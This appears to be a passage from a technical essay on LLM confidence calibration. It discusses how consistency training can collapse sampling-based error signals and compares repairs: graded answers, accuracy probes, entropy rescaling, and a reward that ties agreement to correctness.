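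*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposed using a pre-trained model's confidence on unlabelled questions to correct overconfidence in the model trained from it. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, across five Qwen3 models and five datasets, base-model confidence did worse than agreement among samples, whether or not the base model saw the reasoning. Agreement must still have been informative in those models, so the result could differ once consistency training has removed most of the disagreement.

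A few hundred graded answers are enough to detect the collapse if they come from the answers the probe does not flag. In the 1,000-question example, the expected number of errors among 200 unflagged answers rises from 20 before training to about 69 after. This difference would be obvious, since the sampling error is roughly four to seven percentage points. Grading flagged answers would not reveal the collapse, because 75% of them are wrong both before and after training.

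A developer could use the same answers to train an accuracy probe. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labels were enough on familiar questions. Such probes can detect some errors that the model repeats in every sample, but this has not been tested after consistency training. The developer would also have to grade new answers when the questions change.

Graded answers can also turn entropy into a probability of error. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled answers from a fixed model and measured their spread $s$. They then used graded answers to fit two numbers, $A$ and $B$, in

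$$p=\sigma(As+B)$$

and trained the model to state the resulting probability. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, its calibration error was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model trained directly on correctness. The AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.815 against 0.834. Because the samples and the answers being judged came from the same fixed model, the targets weren't out of date.

This rescaling can't repair a collapsed target, because it leaves the order of the questions unchanged. In the example, it would assign a 75% chance of error to each of the 40 answers flagged by the refitted probe and a 34% chance to each of the other 960. Both figures would be correct on average, but they wouldn't help a user find the 330 errors among the unflagged answers.

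**Rewards that tie agreement to correctness.** The reward proposed by Yu and colleagues goes to the source of the problem, because its extra term favours agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. Take the invented question from the previous section, where refusals start at 40%, the wrong answer A at 30%, the correct answer B at 20% and another wrong answer at 10%:

| Answer | Extra term alone | With one point for correctness |
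|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Other (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On its own, the extra term would give the correct answer the lowest reward because few samples agree with it. Yu and colleagues prove that, more generally, the term never directly rewards a switch from a wrong answer to a right one. It favours spreading answers out when most are wrong and collapsing onto one answer when most are right. They therefore add the ordinary reward for correctness and increase the weight of the extra term during training. In this example, B keeps the highest reward until that weight exceeds 1.43.

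Besides the improvement on Llama described earlier, the method raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.788 to 0.868 for a Qwen model and from 0.743 to 0.805 for a Mistral model. Training used 10,000 HotpotQA questions, and the averages include three datasets not used in training. Accuracy on HotpotQA was about one to four percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone.

A developer who can check every training answer has less reason to reward agreement. This repair is therefore most useful when answers are available for some subjects but not others, because the gains on the three other datasets suggest that a model can learn to vary its wrong answers on one kind of question and keep doing so on another.
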